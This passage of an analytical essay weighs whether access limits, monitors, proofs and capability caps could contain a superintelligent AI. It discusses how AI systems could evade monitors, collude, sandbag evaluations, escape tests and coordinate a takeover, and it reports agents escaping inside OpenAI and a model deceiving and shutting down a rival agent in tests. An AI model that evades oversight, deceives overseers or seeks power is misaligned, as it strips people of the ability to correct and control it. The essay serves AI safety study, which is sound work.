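| Scenario | Regular | Superintelligent | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% known at the start, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
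| 70% known, three useless for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known, nine useless for each real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, nine useless for each real one | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital setting, the chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's speed-up over the regular agent from 8.6 to 2.8. The superintelligent agent spends very little time on useless tests, so compulsory waiting makes up most of its total. The regular agent was already slow, so waiting increases its total by a smaller proportion. Similarly, if one traveller needs 10 minutes for a journey and another needs 90, and both then queue for 40 minutes at a border, the first goes from being nine times as fast to 2.6 times as fast. Luuk adds that the intelligent agent puts off expensive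 tests, so it gets through the cheap ones quickly and then faces many gates in a row.

However, a smaller advantage doesn't make anyone safe. In absolute terms, the digital chokepoints delayed the regular agent more (by about 56 units) than the superintelligent one (by 41). Even with the chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finished at 51.5, well before the regular agent finished without them (90.3). All the agents also ended up with about the same gains, so if those gains included the means to cause a catastrophe, the chokepoints would only have postponed it.

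In the same simulation, lower intelligence caused more delay than chokepoints did. Replacing the superintelligent agent with a regular one raised the digital time from 10.5 to 90.3, while the chokepoints raised it only to 51.5. Luuk acknowledges that this could favour limiting intelligence instead. He replies that nobody could reduce an AI's intelligence in time if it improved itself very fast, and that limits on access and knowledge would have time to work if it improved slowly. He adds that developers want more intelligent systems, and that a less intelligent agent with enough access can still do great harm.

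Luuk's main results give little support to his other proposal, keeping dangerous knowledge from the agent. The superintelligent agent finished sooner in the digital setting, where it began with 10% of the knowledge, than in the two scenarios where it began with 70%. But those scenarios also differ in other ways. Luuk reports that in a separate comparison, with the other settings equal, agents that knew less at the start took longer.

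### Gates that can refuse

The appendices to Luuk's paper show that a chokepoint in the model is only a delay. It adds the same time whether or not the test succeeds, and the agent is never refused. A real committee that can reject a request is a stronger limit. In another respect the model's chokepoint is stronger than any real one, because Luuk defines its delays as ones "that no amount of intelligence can bypass". The agent can't forge an approval, mislead the person who gives it or find another way in. Critics expect a superintelligence to do exactly these things, but the simulation rules them out by assumption.

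This result depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose the superintelligent agent could avoid nine-tenths of its 41 units of delay, while the regular agent had to wait through all of its own. The superintelligent agent would finish in 14.6 units and the regular agent in 146, a speed-up of 10, compared with 8.6 without any chokepoints. Chokepoints that only the superintelligent agent can evade would therefore increase its lead.

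This view is stronger when the limits are enforced by mechanisms that can block an action. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose machines whose secure hardware acts only after checking a mathematical proof that the action meets a written specification. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, would not run without a proof of safety. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the checker can be far less intelligent than the agent that supplies the proof. No agent, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

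But a proof covers only what somebody has described mathematically. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that such proofs are about mathematical computers, while real computers obey physical laws that people may have to revise. A correct proof about a program doesn't help if the chip misbehaves when it overheats. The specification can also be hard to write. An engineer can specify that a machine must not make any DNA sequence on a certain list, but defining mathematically what is safe for people is much harder.

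### Purely digital settings

Luuk makes an exception for entirely digital settings, where an agent can run many tests at once and get the results almost immediately. If it can also reach something important without passing an independent gate, it may act before anyone can respond. His examples are money transfers at machine speed and cloud systems that anyone with the right credentials can reconfigure. He proposes putting "physics in the loop" by requiring physical keys or approval from several people, and adding compulsory delays to the most important digital actions.

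This exception is broad, since AI agents do most of their work on computers. The remedy also sacrifices some of the speed that makes them useful, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to gradually remove such gates. A bank could require two people with keys to approve its largest transfers, but it could hardly do so for every card payment, and a patient agent might avoid the check by keeping its thefts small.

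### Persuasion and hidden flaws

A superintelligence might also persuade people to give it more access or authority. Luuk answers that organisations can require more than one person's consent and confirm each request through a separate channel. An agent that can try to persuade thousands of people would break a weak system sooner, but a single conversation would not defeat a well-designed one. This seems right if the agent deceives one clerk, but it is less convincing if the agent gives excellent advice for years and its principals decide that requiring a second approval wastes time. They would then remove the safeguard themselves, without the agent having broken any rule.

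Other critics hold that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most important powers, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if this is true, limits on access are futile in the end and only the agent's motives can keep people safe. But he denies that superintelligence alone makes the limits futile. The agent would have to locate the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could depends on how people have built the particular system.

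Some evidence supports the critics' premise. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could give a program permissions nobody meant it to have. The AI also drafted repairs, so the same ability helps defenders who use it first. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, while a lock that opens only with a key in somebody's pocket has far fewer places where a flaw could exist. Luuk's reply therefore works much better for small, simple gates than for ordinary software. Limits on access would bind an agent of any intelligence only where the gate had no flaw that the agent could use, and the gate's builders would have to judge this despite being less intelligent than the agent.

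## The view that outside control fails once the capability gap is large enough

Some writers argue that a superintelligence would look for any mistakes in the controls placed on it, and conclude that outside control works only while the controller and the controlled are fairly close in capability. They give several separate reasons, which differ widely on how large the gap must be before control fails. Most of these writers leave aside whether an AI would want to escape, and ask whether anyone could contain it if it did.

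### One missed flaw

The best-known reason is that whoever is in control has to find every flaw in the safeguards, while whoever is being controlled needs to find only one. In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom pointed out that human hackers find bugs all the time, and doubted that anyone could be confident that a superintelligence wouldn't. Hinton made a similar point about cyberattacks during a panel discussion in Las Vegas. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Hinton had heard that defenders may have more resources, and answered that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. He didn't believe that people could keep control of superintelligent systems by outthinking them.

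How bad this is for the keepers depends on the size of what they have to guard. Suppose a barrier has *N* places where a flaw could exist, and that its builders leave a flaw in each place with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that the barrier has no flaw at all is

(1 − ε)^*N*

If each place where a flaw could occur has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing one, a simple lock with 10 such places has a 99% chance of being flawless. A program with 1,000 places has about a 37% chance, and one with 10,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. A more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw that exists, but however capable it becomes, its chance of getting through the simple lock stays at or below 1%, because 99% of the time there is no flaw to find.

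This assumes that the builders can list the places where a flaw might be. Yudkowsky has long argued that they can't, because a superintelligence would know facts about the world that they don't. In his example, a medieval engineer with the complete plans for an air conditioner would not predict that cold air would come out, because he wouldn't know that a gas cools as it expands. Similarly, the builders of a barrier might see its weak points without recognising them as weak points. Nobody can quantify such weak points, so the argument is hard to refute and hard to turn into a probability.

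Barriers with ordinary flaws can fail against agents much weaker than a superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI that year and reached the internet, though nobody called them superintelligent. The argument from missed flaws therefore doesn't set a fixed capability gap at which control fails, and neither Bostrom nor Hinton named one.

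### What a proof about programs shows

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm, so the keepers would have no sure way to check every program before running it.

Their proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, somebody could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program as its input. The contrary program runs for ever if the procedure predicts that the input program would stop when given its own text, and otherwise stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the procedure predicts, so the procedure can't exist.

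Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always says correctly whether program *R* will harm people when it runs on input *D*. Take any program *T* that only calculates, with an input *I*, and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. When *T* stops, do something harmful.

The new program does harm if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise never reaches the second step. Harm could therefore be used to determine whether *T* stops on *I*, for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

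The proof is linked to superintelligence by the assumption that such a system could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. But the proof applies just as well to very simple programs. A few lines of code could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and open a floodgate if they found one. This code has no intelligence, yet before Andrew Wiles completed his proof of the theorem in 1994, nobody could have said for certain whether the gate would ever open.

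We now know that the gate will stay shut. The theorem only rules out a procedure that settles every case, and people can often settle a particular one. An engineer in 1980 could also have easily made the program safe, without predicting anything, by disconnecting the floodgate.

Overseers can also err on the side of caution by running only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, and refusing all others, including many that are safe. The theorem rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless, but not a strict checker like this one, so the paper's title is considerably stronger than its proof supports. The proof also doesn't depend on a capability gap.

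### From more capable to unbeatable

Being more capable than one's keepers does not imply being able to defeat any limit they set, though people often assume it does. Results in games encourage this assumption. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue in their essay *The Problem* (2025) that AI will not stop at human level. They note that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

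In Go, however, both players start with the same resources. Even the best possible chess player can't checkmate a beginner with only a king left. If an agent has too few resources, no amount of capability is enough, so the inference from Go isn't valid in general.

The better reply is that nobody would pay billions of dollars for a system and then leave it almost no means to act. Principals want work done, so the agent needs information, tools and people who act on its advice. The more of these it has, the smaller the capability gap at which it could overcome the remaining limits. An agent that controls a company's computers might only need to be somewhat better than the security staff. Bensinger and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including military ones. That is a large gap, but they don't say how to weigh it against the access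 the system is given.

### A chief executive who thinks too slowly

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks people would have no real control over a superintelligence even if it meant well. His paper *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that it would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be either impossible or meaningless. He compares the person it answers to with a human chief executive who is far slower than the company. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he says such systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and keep enormous amounts of information in mind at once.

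If a chief executive's staff worked 100 times as fast as the executive, they would get through 100 working days, or 20 weeks, in one of the executive's days. A question that took the executive an hour to answer would hold them up for two and a half of their weeks. They would soon bring fewer questions, and by the time the executive noticed a bad decision, they would have built months of work on it.

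A principal can still take away an AI's speed advantage by pausing it while people check its work. Suppose the system does 100 hours' worth of human work in an hour, and people can check work in a tenth of the time they would need to do it. They need ten hours to check each hour of the system's output, so even with the pauses it produces 100 hours' worth of work every 11 hours, about nine times as much as one person. Full review is possible and even worthwhile at this speed, but a rival who skips it gets 11 times as much work out of the same system.

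In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre also expects competitive races and economic pressure to delegate to undermine whatever control measures exist. If speed were the only problem, control would depend on whether principals were willing to slow the system down enough to supervise it, so someone who thinks regulators can stop a race has less reason to accept his argument. Complexity is harder to deal with, because extra time doesn't help a supervisor who can't understand the work. Aguirre gives a rough estimate of the gap in speed but doesn't estimate the gap in understanding.

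Aguirre also distinguishes being safe from being in control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of parents, who try hard to keep their children safe but are not controlled by them. A chief executive, on the other hand, can give orders to employees who disagree with everything the executive stands for. If Aguirre is right, people might live safely alongside a well-meaning superintelligence, but they would have to trust it.

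### When the governed can't follow the reasoning

Political theorists have hardly considered how to control agents far more capable than their overseers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that they have always assumed that governors and the governed can roughly follow each other's reasoning. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent citizen can understand it because the judge and the citizen have the same kind of mind.

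Rost imagines a superintelligence with one limited public job, such as checking whether states are keeping to a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must regularly renew its authority. Rost assumes it at least tries to do the job, so the failures don't depend on bad motives. The arrangement has to pass on six dimensions, which Rost first tries out on existing institutions.

| Dimension | Question | Existing example | Verdict for a superintelligence |
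| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons behind its decisions? | A secret algorithm that advises judges on sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
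| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails, but better design might mend it |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it breaks down? | Financial regulation since 2008 | Fails, but better design might mend it |

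Subsidiarity would fail gradually. Legislatures see the system doing well and give it more to do, each time by a proper vote. In an emergency it goes beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because the action worked. Rost thinks firm legal limits, policed by an independent reviewer, might prevent this. To preserve resilience, several systems would check one another, so that no single breakdown is fatal.

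Legitimacy fails if people can see every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not follow it. Disclosure wouldn't solve this problem, though it would have solved the one with the sentencing algorithm, whose maker kept its workings secret for business reasons. Rost concedes that this failure would become an engineering problem if better tools could make the reasoning understandable.

Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's demanding standard of non-domination, people are dominated if someone has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with them, even if that ability goes unused. A superintelligence more capable than all its overseers would have this ability no matter how kindly it behaved.

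Rost's finding of failure on four of six dimensions is weaker evidence that outside control must fail than it seems. A perfectly obedient and benevolent system could still fail on legitimacy and non-domination, so these failures don't show that anyone would lose the ability to stop it. Rost doesn't count corrigibility, the dimension closest to outside control, among the four. People might make a system correctable by building constraints that no intelligence could get around, though Rost says nobody has demonstrated any at the relevant level. Rost's more worrying finding is that several checks depend on the same ability to evaluate the agent, and so would weaken together.

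Rost calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep these checks working. That makes the claim that the checks fail when the gap is radical almost true by definition, and we still don't know how large such a gap is. A related objection is that such a ruler was bound to fail democratic standards. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This is a fair defence of the standards, but it doesn't show how large the gap must be before the checks fail.

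### Several hundred million equals

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, recounts the abilities that Bostrom called cognitive superpowers, such as hacking software across the world and inventing decisive weapons. Karnofsky then argues that superintelligence isn't necessary, because AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

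He starts from the claim that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10^30 calculations, and that one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second to work as well as a person. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses about 3.2 × 10^21 calculations a year. The amount of computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

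Karnofsky himself estimates several hundred million copies. He says they would outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money and rent more computers, so he thinks their number could soon reach billions.

A large population of AI copies has little power if it runs in a few buildings that people can shut down. Karnofsky acknowledges this but thinks the copies would mostly behave well while companies spread them through the economy, until they saw a good chance of winning. He compares this to revolutions, in which people avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up quickly when they think enough others will join. He also argues that competing companies and governments would not keep one another in check if their AI systems preferred to side with each other.

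That last condition matters most, and Karnofsky openly assumes it, asking readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. Without coordination, hundreds of millions of AI workers are more like a large foreign workforce whose members have different employers. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than rival models in separate sandboxes.

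The security expert Zack Korman rejects this conclusion. In Liron Shapira's interview *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he said that people could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". When Shapira raised the number to a billion minds at ten times human speed, Korman did not change his answer, because he expected smaller disasters to come first and give people a chance to stop things. He is probably right about a country of Einsteins that stays in its data centre and attacks early. But Karnofsky's copies leave the data centre and attack later, after people have given them much of the access they need.

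Karnofsky's argument depends on a capability gap between AIs as a group and humanity. He says it doesn't require any single AI to be more capable than a person. The size of the gap depends on how many copies there are, what they control and how well they work together.

### Christiano's forecast

Christiano thinks AI systems could soon be both superhuman in ability and very numerous. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. He said in the lectures that an attempt by Donald Trump or anyone else to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. His definition doesn't depend on how many people would die, though he thinks many probably would.

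Christiano has no quantitative model and calls all his figures subjective opinions. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about even. He hopes the odds are much better than that, because he doesn't expect developers to go that fast.

Christiano's estimates of near-term risk rose during the autumn. On 9 September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By mid-November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

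Christiano expects such speed from recursive self-improvement, because each advance would provide more and better automated researchers. He wrote in September that algorithms could improve more within six months of full automation than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He called the evidence that this feedback would overcome shortages of computing power very uncertain.

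Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that by November he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months. He cited a set of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems could do fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and around 40% by then. He also said that AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him asking what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

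Developers train these systems to get the highest possible score, and Christiano thinks this could turn them against people by leading them to seek power and hide what they have done whenever that raises the score. He said four more years of progress could lead to billions of systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and he thinks shutting them down would be harder than it sounds.

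Christiano, who describes the gap more fully than most, envisions systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Even so, his estimates don't imply that takeover is certain. On the path without a slowdown, he put the one-year risk of takeover at significantly more than 10% and the chance of superintelligence at about a third. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, takeover would follow within the year in significantly more than 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrives. His figures don't separate the remaining cases, which include systems without the goal of taking over, systems that haven't yet tried, and any that people manage to contain.

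It also matters whether a small loss of control would grow into a large one. Christiano told Patel that if a far more capable system broke out of a test as OpenAI's agents had, it could be hard for humanity to recover. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people don't believe this. He finds it plausible, since a system that has seized its own scoring process may go on to seize whatever could be used to take that process back. But he also says the system might stop once it had its reward, or decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice while it was still practical to undo the damage.

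## The view that outside control buys time but cannot stand alone

Limits that would fail against a superintelligence may still work on the systems that come before it. Carlsmith is most hopeful about outside control for these earlier systems, and thinks people should use the time this control gives them to learn how to shape what an AI wants. Bostrom took much the same position in 2014, calling capability control a temporary and auxiliary measure at best.

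### Guards and bars

Since an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, Carlsmith considers how a developer could restrict each. To restrict capabilities, the developer has to find out what a system can do, then choose what to train into it or remove. This approach has a limit, because a developer who keeps a system from becoming far more capable than people has decided not to build a superintelligence.

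The environment includes the developer's own computers and the world beyond them. Carlsmith divides control of it into oversight, which means noticing bad behaviour and responding to it, and other kinds of hardening. In a prison, the guards provide oversight and the bars are a form of hardening. The guards' job is easier in one respect, because they only need to recognise an escape while it is happening, whereas the architect has to anticipate every way out.

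Carlsmith mainly worries that a very capable AI could use strategies that people would never have thought of, and perhaps couldn't recognise as harmful even while watching them. The restrictions would then fail to block those strategies, and the people monitoring the AI would let it carry them out.

Outside control is weaker when overseers respond slowly. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 bad actions to escape and overseers check one action in a thousand. They have about a 63% chance of checking at least one bad action (1 − 0.999^1000). But if the AI takes all 1,000 within a minute and the overseers need an hour to react, it will have escaped before they can stop it.

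### Help from other AIs

Carlsmith doesn't rule out controlling a superintelligence through its environment. He thinks this would take superhuman skill, either to recognise its strategies as it carries them out or to block them beforehand, and that people would have to get much of this skill from other AI systems.

The difficulty is knowing which systems to trust. Carlsmith calls labour trusted if overseers can assume that the people or AIs supplying it aren't scheming against them. Humans and very weak systems such as GPT-4 count as trusted, but a second copy of the superintelligence doesn't, because it might approve whatever the first copy does. Overseers can test an untrusted AI guard by planting misconduct for it to report, but Carlsmith considers depending on such guards "extremely dicey". An AI clever enough to catch a superhuman scheme may also be clever enough to join one undetected,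 and people would need more superhuman help to catch that.

His solution is to build trust in stages. People and weak AIs check a somewhat more capable system, which then helps them check the next. Every stage has to go well. If there were ten stages and each had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 60% (0.95^10). The stages are unlikely to be independent, though. Experience might improve later checks, but one deceptive system that passed its check could then approve its successors.

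Rewards for cooperation also work less well as an agent gains power. With a reward, an agent obeys if its chance of being caught is at least (*g* − *r*)/(*g* + *P*), where *g* is its gain from misconduct, *r* the reward and *P* the penalty. If the penalty is 4 and the reward is 0.5, an agent that could gain 1 from misconduct obeys when that chance is at least 10%. An agent that could gain 1,000, because it has a good chance of taking over, obeys only when it is at least about 99.6%. It could also seize the reward. Carlsmith still thinks people should offer weaker AIs good terms, though people would need to work out what the AIs want and convince them that the promise is real.

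### Holding capability where limits still work

This view leads to a strategy of keeping the most capable systems at a level where people can still catch or block their misconduct, and using them to work on the problem of motives. Developers would build more capable systems only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for those systems. Carlsmith looks for a "sweet spot" in which AIs could not disempower humanity, given its countermeasures, but could greatly improve its ability to deal with what comes next. He wants a mature science of motivation control well before anyone builds a superintelligence, and both motivation control and outside control at full strength until then.

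The sweet spot may be narrow. Carlsmith expects AI systems' abilities to be lopsided, so a system might be superhuman at hacking while still mediocre at research on AI motives. Developers would then have to hold back the system they hoped to use, or find a way to remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a version of this strategy for the whole industry. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published a statement on 30 November 2026 proposing limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the safeguards for the first threshold should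 concern how well people can monitor the system. The limits would apply even to an AI with perfect aims, on the grounds that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

OpenAI suggested perplexity, together with other evaluations, as a yardstick. As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For example, if a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 and then 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

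In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models on its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1.

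Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay below it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He didn't give a figure for the limit.

### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

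*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The comparison uses scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity doesn't measure advances made after pretraining, and noted that developers test on different texts and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in loss could mean a large jump in ability, so evenly spaced limits would become less cautious as loss fell.

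Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a system to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger pretrained models showed less misalignment, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that models have become better at recognising tests, which makes the fall harder to interpret. If the fall is real, a limit on perplexity alone would discourage the safer way to improve models.

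These objections are reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, which OpenAI had not proposed doing. Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research, place auditors inside companies, and make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus says in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity is at least a better guide than computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing power.

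Perplexity and general ability scores don't show the level of ability at which outside limits stop working. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan's tests of evasion measure this more directly, but only if the system tries its best, and a system aiming for more freedom later would have a reason to fail them deliberately.

### Why the risk was low in 2026

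In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of its most capable models. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought safeguards and training in good behaviour contributed much less. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

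Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It relies heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

The finding matters because limited capability provides some safety, which shrinks as developers improve their models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 5 chance of having harmful aims, a 1 in 100 chance of being able to act on them if nobody stops it, and a 1 in 2 chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a more capable successor has a 1 in 2 chance of being able to act on harmful aims, the risk rises to 1 in 20, even though the safeguards are just as good as before. Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

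In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Carlsmith's strategy calls for strengthening safeguards at this stage, while the models' limited capability still makes up for the safeguards' weaknesses.

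### Holding the level against competitors

People who expect outside control to fail doubt that anyone could keep AIs below a dangerous level, even if they could measure it. In Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that monitoring, along with better-aligned AIs that stay ahead of misaligned ones, can keep the misaligned AIs below the point where they could endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

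Voluntary caps are easy to abandon. In a list included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Outsiders may not even know whether a company is keeping to its limits. Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the original and new dates of a training run it says it delayed.

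Bostrom's objection applies here too. A limited system, however safe, does not by itself stop someone else from building an unlimited one, so if a cautious developer holds back, a careless one may go ahead. So either the limit has to cover everyone who could build an unlimited system, or the limited systems have to help people find and stop any that others build. Carlsmith suggests, for example, monitoring the world's computers for rogue AI activity. But he expects that defending against a superintelligence would take superhuman ability, so limited systems could help stop an unlimited one only if it had not got far ahead of them.

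American companies worry mainly about China. Amodei has argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow closely behind American ones, for instance by training on their models' outputs. An American slowdown would give them less to follow. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Withholding finished models from the public would protect the lead better but wouldn't limit capability, because companies would keep improving their models in private.

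This makes a slowdown look more feasible than Amodei's rule alone suggests, but perhaps not for long enough to develop a science of AI motives. Nobody knows whether that would take months or decades. It is also unclear how large a lead would persuade a government to start slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Some of the usual ways to widen the lead, such as letting AI speed up AI research, would also push capability past the level the strategy is meant to maintain.

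### The cost of waiting

Those who expect ordinary checks to suffice object that the strategy gives up real benefits to avoid a danger that nobody has shown. OpenAI's own statement says that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments. If a more capable system would find a cure two years sooner, holding the system back for two years means that people die whom the cure would have saved. A writer at Tech Trenches has been hearing since 2019 that AI is terribly dangerous, and METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. The worrying behaviour that ITmedia describes, such as Mythos 5 shutting down a rival agent, happened in tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies.

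The objection is right that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind. But people would keep the benefits of every system below the limit and lose only what the next one could have added during the wait. The sudden results in mathematics also suggest that safety at one level of capability is weak evidence of safety at the next. An AI might become equally good at evading its overseers with as little warning.

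Taken alone, that last argument could justify waiting forever, since there will always be an untested next level. Carlsmith's strategy avoids this only if developers say in advance what evidence would let them proceed. OpenAI has said that the first test is of monitoring, but not what result would count as a pass.

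## Can a ruler keep a stronger guardian loyal?

Keeping AI systems at a level where safeguards still work requires some idea of how capable a system can become before the safeguards fail. Political scientists have studied an older version of this problem. A ruler with dangerous enemies needs a general who is better at war than she is, but a general who can defeat her enemies may also be able to defeat her. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reduces the problem to a formula for the point at which the general turns on her.

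### The general's choice

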